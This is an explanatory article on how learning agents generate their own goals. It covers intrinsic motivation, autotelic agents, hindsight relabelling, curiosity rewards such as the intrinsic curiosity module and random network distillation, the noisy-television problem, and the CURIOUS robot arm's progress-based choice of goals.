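# Self-generated goals in open-ended and autotelic learning agents

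## What it means for an agent to set its own goals

Most artificial agents pursue objectives that people write for them. An engineer decides that a program should win at Go, or that a robot should put a box on a shelf, writes a score that measures success, and trains the system until the score is high. Since the early 1990s, a smaller group of researchers has worked on systems that produce some of their own objectives, practise them and check the results. This work grew out of developmental robotics, which builds robots to model how infants learn, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. More recently, researchers have also built such systems around language models.

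*Is this machine playing?* (2026), a paper on language-model agents in a simulated world, sorts earlier work into three groups. Curiosity methods reward an agent for surprise or learning progress. Autotelic methods let an agent generate goals and practise them. Systems such as POET and XLand expand the set of problems or environments an agent faces. All three groups use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

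### Reinforcement learning in brief

Suppose a simulated robot arm sits above a table with three blocks on it, red, green and blue. The *state* of the simulation at any moment is the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the blocks. The agent is the program that controls the arm. It picks an *action*, such as a small movement of the gripper, and the simulator computes the next state. The agent then receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Its *policy*, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns states into actions. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward over an attempt, called an *episode*. Later rewards usually count for slightly less than earlier ones.

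An engineer sets the goal of a simulated robot arm by writing a reward function. If she wants the red block in the left corner, she writes a function that gives a reward when the block is there. Without that function, nothing favours one movement of the arm over another. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, starts from this reward-free setting, where the agent has to acquire a repertoire of skills without being told which ones.

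### What counts as a goal

Psychologists have a definition that the survey borrows: a goal is a representation of some future thing that an organism commits itself to approaching or avoiding. Colas and colleagues turn this into a pair,

$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

where $z_g$ is a compact description of the outcome and $R_g$ is a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved it. For "red block in the left corner", $z_g$ could be the three coordinates of a point on the table. $R_g$ could measure the distance from the red block to that point and return 1 if it is below a few centimetres and 0 otherwise.

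The agent needs the reward function to tell whether it has succeeded. It also needs the coordinates that describe the goal, because a reward function alone defines one fixed task, as in the previous paragraphs, with no way to specify a different one. The policy can take this description as a second input alongside the state, so a single network can learn to put the red block in any corner. Researchers call this a *goal-conditioned policy*. In the survey, a skill is a goal together with a policy for reaching it.

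The survey also includes systems in which the description $z_g$ is a target image, a choice from a short list of objectives, a set of weights that balances several objectives, or an English sentence such as "put the cylinder in the drawer". The matching $R_g$ changes accordingly. For coordinates, $R_g can use a distance, so checking that a red block is within five centimetres of a point takes one line of code. For a sentence, somebody has to write or train a classifier that recognises the states that satisfy it, and for "build something tall" that takes much more code.

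### Two kinds of intrinsic motivation

An agent that gets no reward from an outside task needs another learning signal, usually called *intrinsic motivation*, a term from psychology for doing an activity for its own sake. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, classified the ways to compute such a signal. Their companion paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, refines the definition, first distinguishing "intrinsic" from "internal", which are often confused. A child who does his homework to avoid punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. If he does it to get a good job one day, the motive is internal because it comes from his own plans, but still extrinsic because the homework serves a separate end. His motive is intrinsic if he does the homework because he enjoys the problems.

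Oudeyer and Kaplan propose that a machine's motivation is intrinsic if the signal behind it depends on how pieces of information compare with each other, such as whether an observation is new or expected, and not on what the information is about. By this test, a robot that seeks surprises of any sort is intrinsically motivated, but one that seeks its charger when the battery runs low is not, even though the battery gauge is inside the robot.

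*Knowledge-based* motivation concerns prediction. The agent carries a model that predicts what will happen next, and the reward grows with the model's error:

$$r(t) = C \cdot \lVert \text{predicted event} - \text{actual event} \rVert$$

with $C$ a constant. Suppose the arm sweeps sideways and knocks the blacks off a small tower of blocks. The model predicted the blocks' positions badly, so the reward is high and the policy shifts towards more sweeping. As the model improves, the reward for sweeping dries up. Variants pay for rare events, or for the drop in uncertainty that an event brings. In none of them does the arm hold a description of a toppled tower as something to bring about. Its behaviour has a direction but no goal in the sense of $(z_g, R_g)$.

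*Competence-based* motivation concerns control. The agent sets a goal, such as having the red block on top of the green one, tries to reach it within a time limit, and then measures how far the final arrangement is from the goal. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe decisions on two time scales, a slow one for choosing goals and a fast one for choosing movements. Each level can have its own reward. Movements are rewarded for reaching the goal, while the choice of goal is rewarded if the goal was worthwhile, even if the arm fails to reach it. One of their proposals gives the highest reward to the goals on which the robot does worst. Another rewards goals on which it is improving, an idea that the CURIOUS system later applied to a robot arm.

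The two motivations can produce quite different behaviour because being able to predict a situation is only loosely related to being able to change it. A robot arm might predict perfectly that a block pushed over the table's edge will fall, yet be unable to stack two blocks.

### Autotelic agents and their loop

Colas and colleagues propose the word *autotelic*, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, goal), for competence-based agents. Ideally, an autotelic agent is intrinsically motivated to represent, generate, pursue and master its own goals. In practice, their survey applies the term much more broadly, to any architecture in which the agent selects its own goals, even if engineers wrote the list of possible goals and the functions that check them. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses "autotelicity" even more loosely,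 for the ability to define goals autonomously.

The survey acknowledges that, under this low threshold, the game-playing system Agent57 can count as autotelic even though its designers never spoke of goals. At the start of each episode, Agent57 picks a number that sets the balance between outside reward and curiosity reward. If one treats that number as a goal description and the mechanism that picks it as part of the agent, Agent57 qualifies without any change to its code. The label therefore depends partly on where an observer draws the agent's boundary, which matters later for the question of whose goals these are.

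With the three-block arm, one pass through the general loop runs as follows.

1. **Sample a goal.** The agent observes the table and draws a goal description, for instance "red block at point A". Early in training the draw is close to random.
2. **Act.** The policy receives the state and the description and moves the arm for a fixed number of steps. The gripper clips the red block, which slides past A and stops at point B.
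3. **Store the attempt.** Each step (state, action, next state) goes into a memory.
4. **Relabel in hindsight.** The agent draws a batch of old steps from the memory and, for some of them, replaces "red block at A" with "red block at B".
5. **Compute the internal reward.** The agent applies $R_g$ to each step under whichever description the step now carries. Under A the attempt earns nothing. Under B it ends in success.
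6. **Update the policy**, using these rewards.
7. **Update the goals.** A block that lands on another by accident may add stacks to the goal space. If the agent learns its own $R_g$, it retrains that function here. It also adjusts the rule for drawing goals, perhaps towards those it neither always reaches nor always misses.

Simple agents leave out most of the last step and keep a fixed goal space and a fixed checking function throughout.

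### Why relabelling works

Step 4 changes the goal after the attempt. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a hockey player who shoots wide of the net to the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss. Yet the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, which is useful to know. Changing the goal afterward is valid because the goal influences the agent's actions but not the physics, so the same shot would send the puck to the same place under any goal. The method requires a learning algorithm that can use data gathered while the agent was pursuing something else (an "off-policy" algorithm), and a way to compute, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies.

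In one toy problem, the state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has to match a random target row. It receives a reward of −1 at every step until it does. With 40 bits there are over a trillion rows, so an agent that starts out at random will practically never see any other reward, and it can't learn from a reward that never varies. If the agent also replays each failed attempt with the row it reached as the target, at least half of the replayed attempts contain a success. A standard algorithm solved the problem up to 13 bits without this relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

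Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated arm to push a box across a table, slide a puck to a point beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the arm learned none of these tasks. A bonus for visiting rarely seen states, a knowledge-based motivation, brought some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, the arm mastered all three tasks almost perfectly. The best substitute goals were positions that the object reached later in the same episode; positions from random moments in training worked less well. Half of the training episodes for lifting began from a recorded state with the box already in the gripper, but the team later found this unnecessary if some of the targets lay on the table. On a physical robot, the lifting policy at first succeeded in two of five trials, then in all five after the team retrained it with noise added to its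 observations.

This alone does not make the arm autotelic, because the experimenters marked out a region and drew the targets from it at random. Autotelic agents have adopted relabelling, but it only teaches goals that some attempt has happened to reach. For example, an arm that has never left one block on top of another cannot learn to stack blocks from relabelled attempts.

### Four parts to look for

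Systems that set their own goals differ greatly, but they all share four parts. Some of these parts may be combined or supplied from outside the system.

| Part | What it is | In the three-block arm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal space | The set of all goals the agent can represent | Every position of every block within the gripper's reach |
| Goal generator | Whatever produces candidate goals | A routine that draws ten random block positions |
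| Goal selector | The rule that decides which candidate comes next | "Take the one closest to a 50% success rate" |
| Verifier | Whatever decides that the agent has reached the goal | A distance check with a tolerance of a few centimetres |

A purely curious agent has none of these, because it represents no goals. In goal-setting agents, an engineer may have written any of the four. According to Colas and colleagues, in most of the work they reviewed, engineers fixed the goal space in advance and the check was a simple distance measure. The arm in the table is typical. It chooses its next goal, but someone else set the range of goals it can choose from and wrote the test for reaching them.

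Several systems in the survey learn their goal space from experience, usually by training a model on the states the agent has already visited and drawing new goals from that model. These goals stay within the range of what the agent has already encountered. Some later systems use language to go beyond that range, because phrases such as "red block on green block" and "blue block in corner" are easy to recombine into descriptions of arrangements the agent has never produced.

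### Open-endedness

Researchers who study self-set goals often also want to build a system that never runs out of new things to learn. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, formally define open-endedness. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, policies or papers, and an observer tries to predict what will come next. The quantity $\ell(t,T)$ is the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

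*Novelty* means that for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is some $T' > T$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. Whatever the observer knows at time $t$, something harder to predict will come later.

*Learnability* means that $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ for every $T$ and all $t < t' < T$. Seeing more of the sequence always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

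A television that shows random noise fails on novelty, because an observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then sees nothing new. If someone keeps switching it to an arbitrary new channel, it keeps surprising the observer but fails on learnability, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A student of aerospace engineering would find a system that designs aircraft both novel and learnable, but a mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight would find nothing new in them. The answer also depends on the time span. Hughes and colleagues judge AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in simulated 3D worlds, to be open-ended for about a month of training, after which the novelty levels off. They accept that open-endedness is relative in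 this way, but reply that it can be measured once the observer is fixed. They also note that their learnability condition is very strict, because it doesn't allow even one case in which more history fails to help. They suggest a looser version in which such cases only have to be rare.

By this definition, an autotelic agent need not be open-ended. The three-block arm can set itself goals for years, but once it can place every block anywhere in reach, an observer has nothing left to learn from it. An open-ended system also doesn't have to set its own goals. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human players because it kept finding strategies that were new to them and that they could learn from. AlphaGo's only objective was to win at Go.

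### How a language model becomes an agent

Some of the more recent goal-setting systems don't train a policy and instead rely on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, the model returns one piece of text and stops, so a programmer wraps it in ordinary code to make an agent. A *prompt* sets out the situation, the objective and the available commands. *Tools* carry out the commands. If the model driving the three-block arm writes "pick up red", the surrounding program moves the gripper. The model keeps no record between calls, so the program stores text in a *memory* and copies relevant notes into later prompts. A *loop* adds each result to the next prompt and calls the model again. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes a well-known design by Park and colleagues in which each agent starts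 from a written backstory that includes its occupation, relationships and goals, and from time to time queries the model for generalisations about its own values. *COMPASS* (2026) cites AutoGPT as a program that splits a high-level goal into subtasks and then plans, acts and revises in a cycle.

In these agents a goal is a piece of text, so the goal space is in principle anything one can put into words. This makes it harder to check whether a goal has been reached, because a sentence doesn't come with a distance measure. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023), the language model proposes the goals, relabels the attempts and determines which of them succeeded. These agents can also learn without any change to the model's parameters. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, does this by saving verified skills to a library.

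## Curiosity rewards, which drive exploration without a stated goal

Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber built an early system with knowledge-based motivation. Its controller earned reward whenever a second network, the *world model*, failed to predict the next observation. Once the model had learned a situation, the controller moved on to something the model could not yet predict, an effect Schmidhuber called boredom.

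Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes this design and a flaw he found in it. In a partly random world, the model keeps making errors in the random parts however long it trains, so the controller keeps returning to them. He therefore rewarded the controller for improvement in the model's predictions. Another network estimates how reliable those predictions are in each situation, and the reward is the change in that estimate after each observation. He tested this in a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, the only alternative he compared.

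### The intrinsic curiosity module

An agent that learns from a video game's screen has a much harder prediction problem, because the screen has thousands of pixels, many of them irrelevant to anything the agent does. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could watch the leaves indefinitely. The researchers knew of Schmidhuber's remedy, which rewards improvement in prediction, but saw no computationally feasible way to measure that improvement in a large network, so they changed what the agent predicts.

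The *intrinsic curiosity module* starts with an encoder, a network $\phi$ that compresses each game state $s_t$ (the current frame and the three before it) into 288 numbers, called features. Two models use these features.

The *inverse model* receives the features of two successive states, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$, and predicts which action $a_t$ the agent took between them. Its errors train the encoder. Anything on the screen that helps to identify the action, such as the view shifting when the agent turns left, tends to stay in the features. The leaves don't help to identify the action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them.

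The *forward model* receives $\phi(s_t)$ and the action, and predicts the features of the next state, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The curiosity reward is its squared error, multiplied by a constant $\eta$:

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The policy learns to maximise this reward plus whatever reward the game gives.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the shooter game Doom, where the only outside reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, a standard learner never found it, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. The curious agent still learned this when white noise replaced 40% of the image, which badly hurt a version that predicted pixels. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, though the team ran each method only three times.

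They also removed outside reward altogether. In *Super Mario Bros.* the agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It got stuck at a pit that takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to clear. Every failed jump killed the character, so the agent never saw past the pit and had no reward to encourage it to cross.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

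In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They hid the score from the agents. They also hid the signal that an episode had ended, which would have revealed part of the task, because in many games an agent that only tries to stay alive will score well.

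The curious agent collected more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games when it used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when it used an untrained encoder with random weights. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agent scored points as a by-product of seeking novelty. Each hit leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks, while losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game emulator broke down. A Mario agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game in parallel discovered 11 levels.

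Beating a random player is a low bar, and the curious agent did worse than random in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues suggest that the good results are partly due to how games are designed. Designers put new scenery and challenges along the route to winning, so an agent that seeks novelty follows much the same route. In an environment that nobody designed for players, seeking novelty may not lead to success.

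### Why a noisy television holds the agent

Schmidhuber's problem with random worlds is now known as the *noisy-television problem*. Suppose a curious agent passes a screen of 100 pixels, each of which turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at every step. The best prediction $m$ for a pixel $x$ is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-m)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(x) + (\mathbb{E}[x]-m)^2 \;\geq\; \mathrm{Var}(x) = 0.25$$

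The whole screen yields an error of 25 per step. That is the error of a perfect model, so more training cannot reduce it.

Now suppose a new corridor yields an error of 100 on the first visit and each visit halves it. The corridor's total reward is 100 + 50 + 25 + …, which never exceeds 200. The television gives 200 in eight steps and keeps giving 25 per step. Even if each later reward counts 1% less than the one before, watching forever gives a total of 25/(1 − 0.99) = 2,500, so an agent that maximises reward will stay with the television. If the agent were instead rewarded for reducing its error, the television would give 25 − 25 = 0 at each step, while the corridor would give 50 + 25 + … = 100 in total.

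Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a 3D maze by adding a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the exit reliably. Features from an inverse model helped little, plausibly because the agent's own actions caused the noise, unlike the white noise in the Doom experiment. A changed picture is good evidence that the agent changed the channel, so the features would include information about the picture.

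### Random network distillation

Two months later came a method whose prediction problem contains no randomness. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks. The *target* network $f$ has random weights that never change, and turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers. The *predictor* $\hat f$ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce that list. The bonus is the remaining error:

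$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Although the target's output has no meaning in itself, the method works because a neural network is usually more accurate on inputs that resemble its training data, so a large error signals an unfamiliar observation. The team tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros and varied the number of examples of another digit. Its error on unseen images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. In principle, the predictor could learn to match the target on every input, which would remove the bonus everywhere, but ordinary training did not generalise that far.

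The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character collects keys and avoids traps across many rooms, with hundreds of steps between rewards. These are average scores after training on nearly two billion frames for the three agents that the team ran:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Random network distillation plus game score | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier result without demonstrations or access to the game's memory | 3,700 |
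| Same learner, game score only | 2,497 |
| Same learner, bonus for errors in predicting the next observation | 400 |

The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even with no game score to learn from, an agent explored 21 rooms in one run. The method did not help in Pitfall!, where it averaged −3 against a human average of 6,464.

The score of 400 reflects an unintended case of the noisy-television problem. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random. An agent at the edge of a room therefore could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next room, and the agent with the ordinary prediction bonus kept going back and forth between two rooms.

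Once the distillation agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to achieve, which keeps the bonus high. Their training setup may have contributed, since the curiosity reward continued past "game over" and the agent lost less by dying. The bonus does not distinguish between states that are rare because they are far away and states that are rare because most attempts to reach them are fatal.

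### How well the remedies work

Random network distillation uses a deterministic prediction target, but its inputs can still be random. The target network's output for any given screen of television static is fixed, but every screen of static is a new input. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) therefore tests two versions of the method, one that receives the agent's position in a grid and one that receives the pixels on the televisions there.

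In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared several remedies in a simple task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, one extra action froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers.

| Source of the curiosity reward | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, with noise | Relative loss |
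|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Prediction error minus an estimate of the noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Improvement of the model | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

The last row is their own method, a modern form of Schmidhuber's reward for improvement. The CURIOUS robot arm applies the same principle to its choice of goals. Noise reduced the method's coverage the least, but without noise it covered less ground than two of the other methods. Its lead in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied by about 15 percentage points over five runs, compared with about 5 for disagreement among models. Hou and colleagues still describe exploration around noise as an open problem, and *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026)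 proposes another stand-in for learning progress.

### What has overtaken these methods

Newer methods have long since passed the 2018 scores. Go-Explore and its successors store promising game states and return to them directly, so the agent does not have to learn how to reach them again. *TopoExplore* (2026) still uses Go-Explore as its baseline on Montezuma's Revenge.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, argue that training a policy on a curiosity reward is wasteful because the reward keeps changing before the policy has adapted to it. They instead run a group of game copies, 32 in some experiments, and let each take random actions for a few steps. Any copy whose character dies restarts from the state of the surviving copy with the most points. In games with few rewards, many copies tie, and the method then picks the one with the highest distillation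 error, the novelty measure from 2018. No policy is trained to maximise this error. Once the search has found a good route, a policy learns it backwards from the end. Mhammedi and Cohan report that their method explores with about a tenth of the game steps that curiosity rewards need, and that it achieves the best scores so far on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture among methods without game-specific knowledge. It requires a simulator that can jump back to a saved state, which a physical robot cannot do.

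*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that learns from a single stream of play, without saved states, and develops its own extended skills. Lintunen and Machado claim the best results for agents of that kind on ten especially hard Atari games, with some of the largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge. Wayfarer's encoder still trains on a version of the inverse-model task that Pathak and colleagues used.

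### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Researchers have also begun to add curiosity bonuses to the training of language models, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists them among five exploration strategies for such training. In a common form of this training, the model writes a solution to a maths problem and a program rewards it if the final answer is correct. Models tend to settle early on a few ways of answering and stop trying others. The methods of 2017 and 2018 are awkward to apply to language models because they need extra networks, which add considerable complexity at that scale, as *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points out.

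Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to reward rare solutions by sorting them into cells and counting the visits to each cell. Most solutions landed in the same few cells, so the counts could not tell them apart. They then turned to the model's own probabilities. For a response $o$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) to a question $q$, the bonus is the average surprise per token under the current policy $\pi$:

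$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

Gibberish also scores high on this measure, much as static does for a game-playing agent. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus at a fraction of the reward $r$ for correctness:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ sets the cap, $\alpha$ scales the bonus, and the weight $\omega_t$ shrinks during training. The cap stops the bonus from turning a penalty into a reward. Unusual correct answers gain the most, and confident wrong answers lose the most. A second version trains several estimators to predict how well a partial solution will turn out and rewards the model for reaching partial solutions on which they disagree.

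The method scored about three percentage points higher on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, than the same training algorithms without a bonus. That is roughly one more problem solved out of the 30 in each year's set. Dai and colleagues also found that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less and less during ordinary training, and that the surprise bonus reduced this mismatch. The bonus measures surprise in the model's own sentences rather than in an outside world, and people chose the problems and supplied the answers.

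### Direction without a goal

Curiosity rewards can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. The Mario agent dodged enemies, probably because dying sent it back to scenery it could already predict. But it had no stated goal, such as "get past this enemy", that it could select, practise or mark as done, and it kept the skill only while the level was still novel. When Pathak and colleagues moved an agent trained on the first level to the third, it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more training there on curiosity alone, the average fell to 97. The agent had reached a point it could not pass, and everything before that point had become familiar, so it received almost no reward and its policy decayed.

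Montezuma's Revenge has a puzzle that calls for an explicit goal. The last room of the first level is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. A person can plan to save two keys for the last room and tell afterwards whether the plan worked. The distillation agent has only the game's points and a measure of how unfamiliar each screen is. Burda and colleagues found that this gave it too little incentive to save keys, and it solved the puzzle only rarely, by chance.

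Each of Wayfarer's skills learns to push one feature of the agent's experience up or down, and a separate network, trained on the game score, picks which skill to use. The agent can therefore choose which feature to raise or lower. But a skill stops with a fixed probability at each step, whatever it has achieved, so the agent still has no test for whether it has reached a goal.

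## CURIOUS, a robot arm that picks goals by its own rate of progress

An agent with explicit goals can record which ones it reaches and use that record to decide what to practise next. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who helped classify the kinds of intrinsic motivation, has worked on several such robots with colleagues at Inria, a French computing institute. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017) described the general method in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* and tried it on a physical robot.

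### Goal exploration processes

In a goal exploration process, a goal is any function that scores a whole attempt, such as one that measures how closely a ball followed a chosen path. The agent runs two loops in parallel, one that tries goals and stores the results, and one that uses the stored data to train a more accurate policy. As with hindsight relabelling, an attempt at one goal can help the agent learn to reach others.

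The robot used a memory of past arm movements and their results as its policy, rather than a neural network. For a new goal, it looked up the movement whose result came closest and varied it slightly. To set a goal, it chose an object and then drew a random target for that object. It chose the object mostly by learning progress, so objects on which it was improving came up more often. To measure this progress, the robot made a fifth of its attempts without varying the movement and compared each result with what it had achieved on the most similar earlier goal.

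The physical robot had a four-jointed arm facing two joysticks. The right joystick moved a small toy robot, which could hit a tennis ball that set off lights and sounds. Nobody told the robot that the joysticks were tools. Random arm movements touched the left joystick about 2.9% of the time. The robot reached the right joystick in 3.3% of attempts while practising with the left one, and moved the toy in 23% of attempts while practising with the right one. Each object it learned to move therefore made the next one easier to discover.

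Forestier and colleagues also built a simulated arm that could pick up sticks to drag toys, and a Minecraft scene where the player needs a pickaxe to break through diamond blocks and reach a cart. They divided the possible positions of each object into cells and counted the share of cells that an agent reached. The medians for one object in each setting were:

| How the agent chose what to practise | Magnetic stick (simulated arm) | Diamond blocks (Minecraft) | Right joystick (physical robot) |
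|---|---|---|---|
| By learning progress | 61% | 84% | 18% |
| At random | 36% | 77% | 11% |
| In an order that the researchers wrote | 67% | 100% | 17% |
| Always the same hard target (toy, cart or ball) | 0% | 3% | 0.4% |

Agents that practised only the hard target never got near it, because they never learned to use the tools. In the two simulations, a sequence of goals written by the researchers worked as well as or better than choosing goals by learning progress, but writing it required knowledge of the task. On the physical robot, learning progress gave slightly better results than the written sequence for the right joystick and for sounds.

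All three settings included objects that the agent could not control, such as a simulated cat and dog that wandered at random. When the team removed these objects from the simulated arm's world, choosing goals at random worked about as well as choosing them by learning progress. Random choice did worse when the objects were present, but choosing by learning progress did not. In that experiment, measuring progress helped mainly by keeping the agent away from objects it could not learn to control.

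How the agent varied old movements mattered at least as much. It changed only the part after the object began to move, so that it would still grasp the stick before trying something new with it. Near the end of training, 95% of the attempts aimed at the stick moved it, compared with 7% when the agent varied the whole movement.

### One policy for several kinds of goal

A memory of past movements works poorly when starting positions vary. In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) replaced it with a single neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They used a simulated arm and two cubes on a table, and sorted the arm's goals into *modules*, each a set of possible targets with a test for success.

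| Module | Target | Test for success |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | A point in space | Gripper within 0.05 units of the point |
| Push | A point on the table | Cube 1 within 0.05 units of the point |
| Pick and Place | A point in space | Cube 1 within 0.05 units of the point |
| Stack | The spot on top of cube 2 | Cube 1 close to the spot and the gripper at least 0.06 units away |

The second condition for Stack stops the arm from earning a success by holding cube 1 above cube 2.

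The network receives the state of the scene, a label for the current module, and a list with a slot for every module's target. All slots except the current module's are zero. This lets one network learn every kind of goal, and it can also use what it learns about moving the gripper in Reach for Push.

CURIOUS applies hindsight relabelling to both modules and targets, so a step recorded during Push can train Stack. For each module, it uses only episodes in which the relevant object moved.

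### How the arm chooses a module

In one episode out of ten, the arm tests itself. It picks a module and a target at random and acts without the random noise that it normally adds for exploration. Its competence $C_i$ on module $i$ is the share of successes in its last 300 self-tests on that module. Its learning progress compares this with the 300 self-tests before them:

$$LP_i = C_i(\text{latest 300}) - C_i(\text{previous 300})$$

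Choosing a module then resembles choosing among slot machines whose payouts drift over time, a problem known as a *multi-armed bandit*. The payout here is the size of the progress, whether up or down. With $N$ modules, the arm picks module $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}|LP_j|}$$

The first term gives every module an equal minimum share, set by $\varepsilon$. The second term divides the rest in proportion to absolute progress. After choosing a module, the arm draws a target within it at random.

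Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the four modules have changed as follows. The absolute changes add up to 0.36, and each module's minimum share is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

| Module | Success rate, before → now | Absolute progress | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20/0.36 ≈ 0.49 |
| Reach | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01/0.36 ≈ 0.07 |
| Stack | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
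| Pick and Place | 0.60 → 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.15/0.36 ≈ 0.38 |

Pick and Place gets more than a third of the practice because the arm is getting worse at it. A neural network that trains on some tasks can lose its ability at others. Because the rule uses the absolute value of progress, the arm returns to a skill when its performance declines. If the rule counted only improvements, Pick and Place would drop to the minimum of 0.05 while the arm was getting worse at it.

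The arm gets little practice at Stack or Reach because its success rate on each isn't changing much. It never succeeds at Stack and nearly always succeeds at Reach. An impossible module would look the same as Stack, so the arm would mostly ignore it without anyone having to label it impossible. Each module still gets a minimum share of practice, in case one like Stack is only too hard for now. If the arm's other skills help it succeed at Stack a few times, its measured progress rises and it practices Stack more. Colas and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.4$ in their experiments, which gives each of four modules at least 10% of the practice.

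The same probabilities determine what the network trains on. With the numbers above, about half of each batch of recorded steps would be used to train Push, including steps from episodes in which the arm was trying to do something else.

### What the arm learned

The first experiment tested the single network, with modules chosen at random. It learned the four achievable modules in about 250,000 episodes, while a set of separate networks, one per module, took about 450,000. A third design combined all the modules into one goal, which required putting the gripper at one point and the cubes at others at the same time. No arrangement satisfied such goals, so this design never received a reward and learned nothing.

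When the arm chose goals by progress, it learned the modules in phases. In all five runs that the team plotted, it learned Reach first and Push second. It then learned Pick and Place before Stack, after it, or at the same time. This order probably depended on early luck, since a few chance successes at one module raise the arm's progress on it, which leads the arm to practice that module more and succeed more often.

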